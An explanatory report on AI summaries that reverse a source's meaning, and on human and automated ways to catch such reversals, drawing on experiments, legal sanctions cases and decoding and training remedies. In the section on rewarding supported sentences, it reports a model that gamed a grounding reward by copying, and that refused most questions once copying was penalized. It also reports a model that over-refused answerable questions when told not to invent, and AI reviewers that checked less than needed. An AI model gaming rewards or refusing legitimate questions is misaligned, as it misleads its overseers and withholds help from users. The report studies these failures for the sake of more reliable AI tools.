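The benefit of showing readers passages may not extend to reversals that only the wider text reveals. A participant who saw three paragraphs about Scotland could reject "Alberta" because nothing in them supported it. For the reversed statement about *Robers*, the same search would probably return the paragraphs on Robers' argument, which seem to support the statement. A reader would need the full opinion to be sure of having the Court's rejection of that argument.

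The experiment gives tentative evidence of this problem. For answers that listed or summarized several points, people with the full PDF were the most accurate. Their lead was statistically significant over the group with explanations but not over the group with passages. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs replication. The participants also had no stake in the results, and a professional might read the evidence more critically.

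### Memory after a misleading summary

A reviewer who has already read a document may feel able to judge a summary of it without opening the document again. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested how far such a memory can be trusted. Participants watched a short animation in which a car turns at an intersection and hits a pedestrian. According to Techno-Science, the participants read a ChatGPT summary of the scene 24 to 48 hours later. For some of them, the researchers had changed one detail in the summary, replacing a stop sign with a yield sign or vice versa.

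Participants then had to name the sign they remembered from the video. The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026) reports that 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. Among the misled readers, believing that an AI had written the text made no significant difference. In this group, 46.3% answered correctly when they believed the author was an AI and 43.4% when they believed it was a human, according to TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*.

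The harm was probably less than the full drop of 39 percentage points. The accurate summary named the right sign, so it may have reminded people who had forgotten it. A group that read no summary would show how much of the gap came from such reminders. An earlier experiment also found a weaker effect. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that people who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than others, but the difference could have been due to chance. A misleading conversation with a chatbot had a stronger effect.

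The new experiment resembles a case where a lawyer reads an opinion on Monday, reads a model's summary of it on Wednesday, and approves the summary from memory. If the summary reverses a detail, the lawyer may now remember the reversed version.

Many reviewers work in the opposite order and read the summary before the source. A Czech news report, volny.centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, argues that human review becomes less reliable if the checker reads a faulty summary before returning to the original record. This claim goes further than the experiment, because participants had to answer from memory, while a reviewer with the opinion open can compare the words directly. A faulty summary can still mislead the reviewer on any point they don't look up, and it may also influence which points seem worth looking up.

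Participants in the PDF experiment saw each answer before they checked it against the article, and those with the full text still missed about a quarter of the errors. Nobody read the article first, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the answer first contributed to the missed errors.

### The cost of a full check

The following figures are assumptions, chosen to show how the work adds up. A lawyer receives a research memo with 60 cited claims, and each has a 2% chance of being a reversal, independently of the others. The chance that the memo contains at least one is

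1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70%

Opening a source, finding the passage and reading enough around it takes four minutes per claim, so a full check takes four hours. Suppose also that the lawyer recognizes 80% of the reversals among the claims checked. If the lawyer checks a randomly chosen share f of the claims, the chance that at least one reversal survives is

1 − [1 − 0.02 · (1 − 0.8f)]⁶⁰

| Claims checked | Time | Chance that a reversal survives (%) |
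|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| 15 | 1 hour | 62 |
| 30 | 2 hours | 52 |
| All 60 | 4 hours | 21 |

An hour of random checks therefore changes little. If the lawyer checks 15 claims and finds nothing wrong, the chance that the memo still contains a reversal is also about 62%, because under these assumptions checking those 15 gives no information about the other 45.

In practice, the lawyer doesn't know the error rate, and a clean sample is some evidence that it is low. But 15 claims are too few to establish much. If k randomly chosen claims all turn out to be right, the highest error rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

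1 − 0.05^(1/k)

which is 18% for 15 claims. The lawyer would need 149 clean claims to show that the rate is below 2%, and the memo has only 60. Even that assumes a checker who never misses an error.

The time needed to check a claim varies greatly. Participants in the PDF experiment needed about 46 seconds with a short news article, while a long judgment may take an hour to read. If all 60 claims come from one report, reading it once and then checking the claims against it may be quicker. If they come from 60 different judgments, four minutes per claim is an optimistic estimate.

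Errors tend to cluster in the same answers, so finding one reversal is a reason to check the rest of that answer, even if the reader had planned to check only a sample.

### Checking by consequence

The same hour is better spent on the claims that could do the most harm. Suppose 15 of the 60 claims are serious, such as a filing deadline or the holding the client's case depends on, and are as likely to be reversed as the others.

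| How the hour is spent | Chance that a serious reversal survives (%) | Chance that any reversal survives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 26 | 70 |
| 15 random claims | 21 | 62 |
| The 15 serious claims | 6 | 62 |

In the last two rows, the memo is just as likely to contain a reversal, but the lawyer who checks the serious claims is much less likely to miss a damaging one.

It is hard to tell which claims are serious, because a reversal can make a dangerous point look harmless. Suppose a leaflet warns that a medicine and alcohol can be fatal together, and the summary states that moderate drinking is safe. That sounds reassuring, so a reader who looks only for alarming statements will skip it. It is safer to ask, for each claim, what would happen if the opposite were true.

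Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a formula for when a check is worth its time. In this model, κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, R is the time needed to fix it now, and c is the time it will cost someone later if it gets through. Checking pays if the chance of an error is higher than

κ / (c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%, so a claim with a 2% chance of reversal is worth checking. If a missed error would take only an hour to deal with, the threshold rises to 10% and the same claim is no longer worth checking. At a 2% chance of reversal, checking saves time on average once c exceeds 260 minutes. The formula works for a wrong figure that someone has to track down and correct, but it works badly for harm such as a patient's injury, which nobody can sensibly express in minutes.

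The formula also helps to explain why citations can both help and harm. A pointer to the right passage makes an error quicker to find, so more claims become worth checking. But if citations make readers believe that errors are rarer than they are, readers will check less. Lijo calculates the loss for a worker who checks too little because of a belief that errors are m times rarer than they really are. Compared with someone who knows the true rate, and as long as both still check something, the worker loses

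κ · (m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per task, including the time that missed errors cost later. With κ = 5 and m = 10, the worker finishes about 12 minutes sooner but causes a total loss of 33.5 minutes.

Lijo tested this idea on AI reviewers that checked short briefs containing nine figures each. When the instructions stated that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it did, the reviewers checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. The experiment used a single model with costs stated in its instructions, and Lijo acknowledges that it is not direct evidence about people.

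### Whether cited answers still save time

A tool can save time even when a lawyer checks every claim in its draft. If the 60-claim memo would take 16 hours to research and write by hand, getting a draft in a few minutes and checking it for four hours saves nearly 12. People also misread sources and copy citations without opening them, so a fair comparison weighs the errors left in the checked draft against those in a memo written by hand.

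The evidence on time saved is mixed, and little of it concerns cited answers specifically. Lijo's review includes GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks. OpenAI said in its announcement that frontier models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Counting the time an expert needs to review each output and redo the failures, the speedup for GPT-5 is only 1.12 to 1.39 times, a time saving of 11–28%. Newer models' work should need less redoing, but even perfect output takes time to review, which by Lijo's calculation limits the speedup to 3.6 times.

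Other studies in the same review had mixed results. Programmers with an AI assistant finished a small task in 56% less time, while experienced developers working on their own projects took 19% longer with early 2025 AI tools. Consultants using AI worked 25% faster on tasks that suited the model. They were also faster on a task chosen to be slightly beyond its abilities, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

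The PDF experiment offers the most direct support for cited passages, which reduced the time per judgment by 28% with no significant loss of accuracy. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) compared an academic search engine with and without AI summaries. Its 30 participants tended to report less work and more confidence in their decisions with summaries, but none of the differences was statistically significant. They also clicked on slightly fewer search results. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites earlier research in which people who saw AI summaries were less likely to click on the links that followed.

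Some of the time saved may therefore come from reading fewer sources. Lijo illustrates this with two analysts who use a model to draft a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other finishes in six minutes and leaves both errors in. In a study that measured only time, the second analyst would appear to have done better.

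Cited answers are most useful when a claim is slow to find but quick to confirm, such as a date in a large archive. The advantage is smallest when the reader has to read most of a document to be sure that its author doesn't later reject the cited passage, because checking then takes nearly as long as reading the document without the tool.

### Who has to check

A client can lose a case because a filing states a court's ruling backwards, even though the lawyer saved the time by not checking it. Courts have responded by holding the lawyer responsible for the filing.

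In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for briefs he had revised with ChatGPT and filed without checking the citations. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were false. A few of the cited cases didn't exist, but many were real and didn't discuss the point he cited them for. The court held that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation in a filing, whatever its source.

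Courts also haven't excused lawyers for relying on someone else to do the checking. In *Al-Haroun v. Qatar National Bank* (June 2025), a solicitor had relied on his client's research. Eighteen of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist, and many of the real ones didn't support the arguments. England's High Court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on a client for legal research. The lawyer in *U.S. v. Farris* had left the checking to his staff, and that didn't help him either.

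These filings also contained invented cases or false quotations, which are easier to spot than a reversal. A brief whose only fault is a reversed holding may go unpunished, because opposing lawyers don't always read the cited cases. In *Noland*, the opposing lawyers didn't notice even the false quotations until the court raised the issue, and the court refused to award them legal fees as a sanction.

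Policies in research and healthcare also make users responsible for the accuracy of AI output, as Irons and colleagues note. Similarly, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to override the output and know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Clubic's *L’IA vous fait croire à des événements qui n’ont jamais existé* contrasts this rule with the memory experiment, in which people who knew that an AI had written the summary were misled about as often as the others. Lawmakers have postponed the Act's obligations for systems in areas such as policing and recruitment until December 2, 2027.

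Making someone responsible for checking a summary doesn't give them time to do it. If each claim takes four minutes to check, an official with ten minutes to approve a 60-claim summary can check only two claims.

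## Ways to prevent and detect reversals

Readers can check only some of a model's claims, so developers have tried to make models write fewer errors and to build software that finds the rest. Several of these remedies clearly help, but most tests count errors of all kinds together instead of counting reversals separately, and at least one remedy can itself cause reversals.

### Giving the document more weight

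Context-aware decoding changes how software picks the next token. The model scores every possible token twice, once with the document in its context and once without. The second set of scores reflects trained knowledge alone. Software then combines the two:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the document − a × score without it

The number a sets the strength of the method, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with a case in which LLaMA, an early Meta model, answered that Argentina had won two football World Cups, although the document listed wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. The table uses invented scores to show how the method could correct that answer.

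| Score | "Two" | "Three" |
|---|---|---|
| With the document | 2 | 1 |
| Without the document | 5 | 0 |
| Adjusted, a = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Adjusted, a = 1 | −1 | 2 |

The document cuts the lead of "Two" from five points to one, but "Two" is still favored by odds of e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. The method moves the scores further in the same direction. With a = 1, the odds become e³, or about 20 to 1, in favor of "Three".

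Shi and colleagues tested this on Longpre and colleagues' altered passages, which contradict well-known answers. With a = 1, the share of answers that matched the passage rose from 9.6% to 37.7% for LLaMA 30B, but only from 73.0% to 77.1% for FLAN-T5 11B, a Google model trained to follow instructions. Answers had to match the expected words exactly, and LLaMA's answers did so for only 23.8% of the unaltered passages, so knowledge conflicts explain only part of its failures. On unaltered passages, the method lowered FLAN-T5's score from 85.5% to 82.5%.

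Context-aware decoding can also turn a right answer into a reversal. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, asked a model who played Dumbledore in the Harry Potter films after the first actor died. The passage stated that Michael Gambon continued the role. Ordinary decoding gave "Michael Gambon", but context-aware decoding and two variants gave "Richard Harris", the actor who had died.

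The formula may explain why. Suppose "Gambon" scores 6 both with and without the passage, because the model already knows the answer. "Harris" scores 3 with the passage, which mentions the first actor, and −1 without it. With a = 1, the adjusted scores are 6 for "Gambon" and 7 for "Harris". The method raises the score of any answer the document makes more likely, whether or not the document's author asserts it. It could therefore also favor a losing argument that a document describes at length, though neither paper tested that.

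Tao and Agrawal propose choosing between the two sets of scores. Their method ignores the document if it barely changes the model's prediction and the model is confident without it. Otherwise, the method uses the scores with the document if the model is confident, and a form of context-aware decoding if not. On 900 examples that separated helpful passages from unhelpful ones, it had the best average result of the methods compared. But a prediction can barely change either because the document adds nothing or because the model is disregarding it, and in the second case the method would preserve a reversal.

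All these methods need the model's token scores, and the suffix method also needs the model's parameters. Tao and Agrawal couldn't run them on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's interface didn't provide the scores. A law firm that subscribes to a chatbot can't add these methods either.

### Favoring words from the document

*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule that raises the score of every token that occurs in the document. The basic version raises each score by the same amount. A second version raises scores more when the document changes the model's predictions more. A third gives a larger share of the increase to tokens that the model is attending to or that resemble the source text in meaning.

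The table compares the second version with context-aware decoding and with AdaCAD, a variant that adjusts *a* according to how much the document changes the prediction.

| Llama 3 8B | Context-aware decoding | AdaCAD | Context-Fidelity Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of short news summaries (score) | 45.8 | 42.8 | 66.9 |
| Correct answers when text and trained knowledge agree (%) | 66.8 | 48.4 | 73.1 |
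| Correct answers when they conflict (%) | 58.5 | 86.5 | 34.9 |

The last row is the closest to a test of reversals, and boosting did worst there. The main comparison also leaves out ordinary decoding, so it doesn't show whether boosting helped with conflicts.

Boosting has a more basic limit, because a reversed sentence usually consists of words from the document. Suppose the next token could be "considered" or "not", with scores s₁ and s₂, and the document contains both. If software adds δ to each score, the odds between them are

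exp(s₁ + δ) / exp(s₂ + δ) = exp(s₁) / exp(s₂)

which is what they were before. The third version can treat the two tokens differently, but only if the model is already attending to the right one.

Zhang and colleagues counted contradictions separately. GPT-4o judged outputs for 200 examples, half of them news summaries and half questions with conflicting passages. It put the contradiction rate at 5% for the third version of boosting, 9% for AdaCAD and 12% for context-aware decoding. These rates are hard to reconcile with the accuracy results, in which the third version answered only 11–36% of the conflicting questions correctly and AdaCAD 74–87%. Either most of the wrong answers didn't contradict the passage, or GPT-4o missed many that did.

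### Training on small differences

The model made an error much like the one in *Robers* when answering a regulator's question about a hydrogen storage facility. The facility operated at 75 megapascals, but the Chinese standard allowed at most 70. The model answered that the pressure must not exceed 75, apparently copying the number from the question. That answer would make a facility over the limit look compliant.

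The example comes from Liu, Chong and colleagues' *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026). They built a test called DetailBench from 172 Chinese, US and EU regulatory documents and 150 synthetic ones. It covers five kinds of error: a wrong limit, a wrong unit, a wrong scope, a wrong level of obligation ("should" instead of "shall"), and a changed or missing condition.

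To train a model, they took a correct answer, changed one detail, and taught the model to prefer the original. Their method, direct preference optimization, minimizes

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where y⁺ is the correct answer and y⁻ the altered one. π is an answer's probability under the model in training, π₀ its probability under the original model, β a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correct answer becomes more likely relative to the altered one. Since the two answers are identical up to the changed detail, everything before it cancels, and training concentrates on the detail. The researchers measured a training signal 3.8 times as strong at the changed tokens as elsewhere. With pairs that differed in arbitrary ways, the ratio was only 1.1.

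| Wrong details, Qwen2.5-7B (%) | 8,000–16,000 tokens | 16,000–32,000 | 32,000–64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22 | 29 | 36 |
| After training | 8 | 11 | 15 |

Across all lengths, the error rate fell from 28% to 11%, compared with 15% after training on the arbitrary pairs. For a version with 72 billion parameters, the error rate fell from 14% to 6%. The smaller model also made fewer errors on financial filings and medical guidelines, without further training on either.

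Only some of these errors are reversals. A wrong limit contradicts the document, and the error rate for limits fell from 30% to 9%. An overly broad scope is often unsupported rather than contradicted, and an omitted detail also seems to count as an error. Liu and colleagues list a context window of 32,000 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model, so some of its errors on the longest inputs may come from text that didn't fit.

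The training also used the same five kinds of change that the test measures, and none of them attributes to the author a view that the author rejects. A developer could build training pairs for this error in the same way, for example by deleting "the defendant argues that" from a correct summary, but these results don't show whether training on them would work.

### Rewarding supported sentences

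Rewarding only correct final answers didn't improve search agents' citations, so developers also reward models for writing sentences that the source passages support. A checker compares each sentence with the passages, and the reward is the share of sentences that pass. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) showed that models learn to earn this reward by copying.

Researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B by having it write eight answers to each question and making the better-scoring answers more likely. The model's support score rose from 87.1% to 98.9%. But the share of its words copied from the passages rose from 39% to 73%, its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and its accuracy fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. When they penalized copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

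Their solution gives credit to single sentences instead of whole answers:

credit = [not copied] × [not empty] × max(0, 1 − ln p / ln 0.5)

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and p is the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence. A sentence counts as copied if at least half its words are in verbatim runs of five or more, and as empty if the question alone supports it. An original sentence scores 0.85 when p = 0.9 and 0 when p = 0.5. Training compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight answers, so a copied sentence doesn't benefit from good sentences around it.

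The researchers tested four models on five sets of questions. At the median, the share of self-written sentences that lacked support fell by 38%, and the models wrote 46% more supported ones. Human annotators confirmed the improvement for Llama 3.1 8B on one set, where the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

These figures combine reversals with unsupported claims, because the checkers only test whether the passages support a sentence. During training, a checker could also accept a paraphrase of Robers' argument because the opinion contains that argument, and the model would be rewarded for a reversal. The trained models also declined to answer less often when the passages didn't contain the answer, which could lead to more unsupported claims.

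### Instructions against invention

Users can tell a commercial model not to make things up, even though they can't retrain it. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested a stricter prompt with this instruction on four models. They hid invented facts in shortened versions of Balzac's novels and asked 30 questions about each. Some questions asked for a stated fact, some required an inference, and some asked about things the text didn't contain. For the last kind, the stricter prompt told the models to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" and added "Don't make it up."

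The instruction barely changed the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek V3.2's faithfulness score rose from 86.7% to 91.2%, and the model still found nearly as many stated facts. GPT-5 mini's faithfulness score rose the most, from 74.1% to 89.8%. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results on the longest input, 272,000 tokens.

| GPT-5 mini, correct answers (%) | Ordinary prompt | Told not to invent |
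|---|---|---|
| Questions about things not in the text | 73 | 90 |
| Questions about stated facts | 89 | 72 |
| Questions that required an inference | 88 | 68 |

The model gained 17 points on questions it should have refused and lost 17 to 20 points on questions it should have answered. It refused more often but did not get better at identifying when to refuse. In one test with ten facts clustered near the middle of the text, its faithfulness score rose from 80% to 100% while its score on stated facts fell from 60% to zero. A model that refused every question would also score 100% for faithfulness.

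Faithfulness in this study means not inventing anything, so it doesn't measure reversals. But a wrong refusal can have much the same effect as a reversal. If a lease limits rent increases and the model tells a tenant that the lease doesn't mention them, the tenant comes away with a false belief about the document.

Telling a model to answer only from the document directly addresses reversals caused by trained knowledge, whereas telling it not to invent things addresses a different problem. The document-only instruction helped in the experiments with false sentences and silent corrections. A more specific version would ask what the author concludes, even if the conclusion seems wrong. That wording follows from those experiments, but they didn't test it.

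### Quotations before sentences

A system that selects quotations before it writes an answer can show the reader the source's exact words. Some evidence suggests that staying close to the source also reduces errors. Pham and colleagues report that in one set of human-labeled answers, 12.2% of the sentences models wrote themselves lacked support, compared with 1.9% of those they copied.

That comparison may overstate how safe copying is, because models may copy when a passage answers the question directly and use their own words when the answer combines several passages. A partly copied sentence can also drop a "not" from the part that wasn't copied.

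The DetailBench experiments tested more directly whether better quotations lead to better statements, and found little effect. Liu and colleagues had also trained their model to reproduce the correct quotation for each requirement. When they left out that part of the training, the score for citing the right evidence fell from 73 to 66 out of 100, but the rate of wrong details rose only from 11% to 12%.

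Quotations therefore help the reader more than they help the model. They would help the reader more if the tool also showed the section heading and the surrounding sentences, so that a phrase like "In his view" stays visible. Even a longer excerpt may not include a rejection of the quoted view that comes pages later.

### Checking the whole document

Many fast checkers accept only about 8,000 tokens, so software has to cut longer documents, and the checker can't find contradictions in the missing text. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a small model that accepts 32,000 tokens and labels each token of an answer as supported or not. It processes a 16,000-token input in about 32 milliseconds.

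The researchers built the test from stories, articles and government reports averaging about 17,500 tokens. They had a model write answers and insert errors into half of them, for a total of 337 samples.

| | 32,000-token checker | 8,000-token checker |
|---|---|---|
| Samples with text cut off (%) | 0 | 95 |
| Recall (share of errors found) | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| F1 (combines recall and precision) | 0.50 | 0.10 |

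The longer window helped a lot, but the better checker still missed 45% of the errors. Its recall and F1 imply a precision of about 46%, so more than half of what it flagged was supported. On short documents, it did slightly worse than an existing 8,000-token checker.

These were inserted errors of all kinds, and the two labels don't separate reversals from unsupported claims. Inserted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, since natural errors can come from passages that are themselves confusing.

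A model may also accept a long document without being able to connect its parts. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues hid a word and measured whether the underlying model could recover it from an earlier mention. It did so reliably at distances of up to about 2,000 tokens and struggled beyond 4,000. A court's rejection of an argument can easily come more than 4,000 tokens after the argument begins.

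### Asking about the claim and its negation

Most checkers check only whether the document supports a claim. A two-sided test also checks whether the document supports the opposite claim, and searches the whole section for evidence of either.

| Support for the claim | Support for its negation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The claim passes |
| No | Yes | Reversal |
| No | No | Unsupported claim |
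| Yes | Yes | A person has to find out which one the author asserts |

The last row shows the main advantage. In the invented report on the night clinic, a checker using a one-sided test would stop at the first paragraph and approve the claim, while a checker using a two-sided test would also find the second paragraph.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a closely related design. It breaks an answer into single claims and compares each with every window of the source. A claim's score is its strongest support minus its strongest contradiction:

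score = max P(support) − max P(contradiction)

The two maxima can come from different windows, so one strong contradiction can give a low score to a claim that fits the rest of the document. But the subtraction discards useful information. If the clinic report's first paragraph supports the claim with probability 0.95 and its second contradicts it with probability 0.90, the score is 0.05. A claim that the report barely mentions, with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.01, gets the same score. A tool that keeps both numbers can distinguish a claim that the report both supports and contradicts from one it barely mentions.

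Taking the strongest result from many windows also causes more false alarms. If each window independently has a 1% chance of producing a false contradiction, 26% of correct claims checked against a section of 30 windows will be wrongly flagged. Larger windows mean fewer chances for error and keep more attributions in the same window as the text they cover, but they also give the checker more text to misread in each window.

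Writing the negation takes care too. "Some patients recovered" and "Some patients did not recover" can both be true, so support for the second doesn't refute the first. The correct negation of the first is "No patients recovered." *Coverage Under Contradiction* built its negated documents by having a model write each negation, then checking in a separate step whether the original and the negation could both be true. If they could, the model tried again, up to three times.

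Long claims need to be split into parts, because a claim is wrong if any part of it is wrong. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a prompt under which a claim counts as refuted if the passages contradict any part of it, even if they support the rest.

*DARE* (2026), a method for checking claims against databases of facts, asks a model for separate confidence scores that a claim is true and that it is false. Its prompt also tells the model to use its own knowledge if the retrieved facts are irrelevant. That may be sensible for checking facts about the world, but when checking what a document says, it would let the model rely on the same knowledge from training that may have caused the reversal.

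The evidence for the two-sided test is therefore indirect. The designs show how to build one, but not how many reversals it would catch in long documents. Entailment checkers also make mistakes on the basic task, as their scores on VitaminC showed. A checker that tends to answer "yes" would find support for both sides of many claims. Asking both questions at least exposes that tendency, while a one-sided test would count each "yes" as support.

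### A second model and shared errors

Developers often have one model check another's work, or have the same model check its own in a separate step. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) uses the second approach on tax cases. The model first calculates the tax, then receives the case again and judges only whether the facts conflict. If it finds a conflict, software withholds the answer. This step checks the input for contradictions rather than the answer against the document. Its three measures would also suit a citation checker: the share of bad cases it catches, the share of good cases it flags, and the accuracy lost by withholding answers.

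Using a second model to check the first helps less if both make the same mistakes. Suppose the first model reverses two claims in 100, and the checker misses 20% of reversals. If their errors are independent, 0.4 reversals per 100 claims get through. But if the passages that confused the first model also tend to confuse the checker, it might miss 60% of the reversals, and 1.2 per 100 claims would get through. A developer who tests the checker only on artificially inserted errors could measure a 20% miss rate when the rate on the first model's own errors is 60%.

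Language models share errors. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance alone would produce 33% if the questions had four options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure doesn't measure how often both models are wrong on the same question, and it doesn't concern statements about documents.

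Adding more checkers doesn't necessarily solve this. Kuhle models a body of research in which a share s of the papers repeat one AI's answer, while the others are right independently with probability q. When the AI is wrong, the majority is still right only if

(1 − s) · q > 1/2

With q = 0.8, this fails once s exceeds 37.5%. The same arithmetic applies to a large panel of checking models. If 40% of them share an error, only 48% of the votes will be right on average.

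Models probably share reversals caused by trained knowledge, since companies train them on much of the same text. A checker that works differently may therefore add more than a second similar model. For example, familiar beliefs don't affect a text search for quoted words. Software can also give the checking model a neutral question, such as what the court decided about the houses, instead of the finished claim, and then compare the two models' answers. That keeps the first model's wording from influencing the second, though both could still misread the same passage.

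### A procedure for a human reviewer

The evidence on how reversals arise suggests the following way to check a cited answer.

1. Start with the claims that would do the most harm if the opposite were true.
2. Turn each claim into a neutral question and answer it from the source before rereading the claim. For *Robers*, the question would be whether the property comes back when the banks take the houses or when they sell them.
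3. Search the source for any quoted words, and read the quotation from the beginning of its sentence.
4. Find out whose view the passage gives. Read back to the last attribution and forward to the author's own conclusion.
5. Look for a "not", an exception, a condition or a limit that the claim has lost, including in other parts of the document.
6. State the opposite of the claim and look for a passage that supports it.
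7. If a claim turns out to be reversed, check the rest of that answer.

The third step has the strongest support, because a text search shows whether the quoted words are in the source. In Verma's test, a search would have exposed most of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted for sentences with quotations. The first step is based on a calculation, not an experiment. The last step is based on the finding that errors clustered in a small number of answers about the TikTok ban.

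The second step is untested. The memory experiment didn't compare reviewers who read the source first with reviewers who read the claim first. The fourth step is based on the legal tools' mistakes, and the experiment with full articles and short passages supports it only tentatively. The fifth and sixth steps adapt methods made for models and haven't been tested with human reviewers either.

An experiment could give reviewers documents and summaries with known reversals, have half of the reviewers follow the procedure, and record how many reversals each group misses and how long it takes. Time matters because a slower check covers fewer claims. If the procedure doubles the time per claim, it has to catch more than twice the share of reversals to find more of them in the same amount of time. That is impossible if a quick look at the passage already catches 80%. If a quick look catches only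 40%, because the author's rejection is pages away, a procedure that catches 90% finds more reversals.
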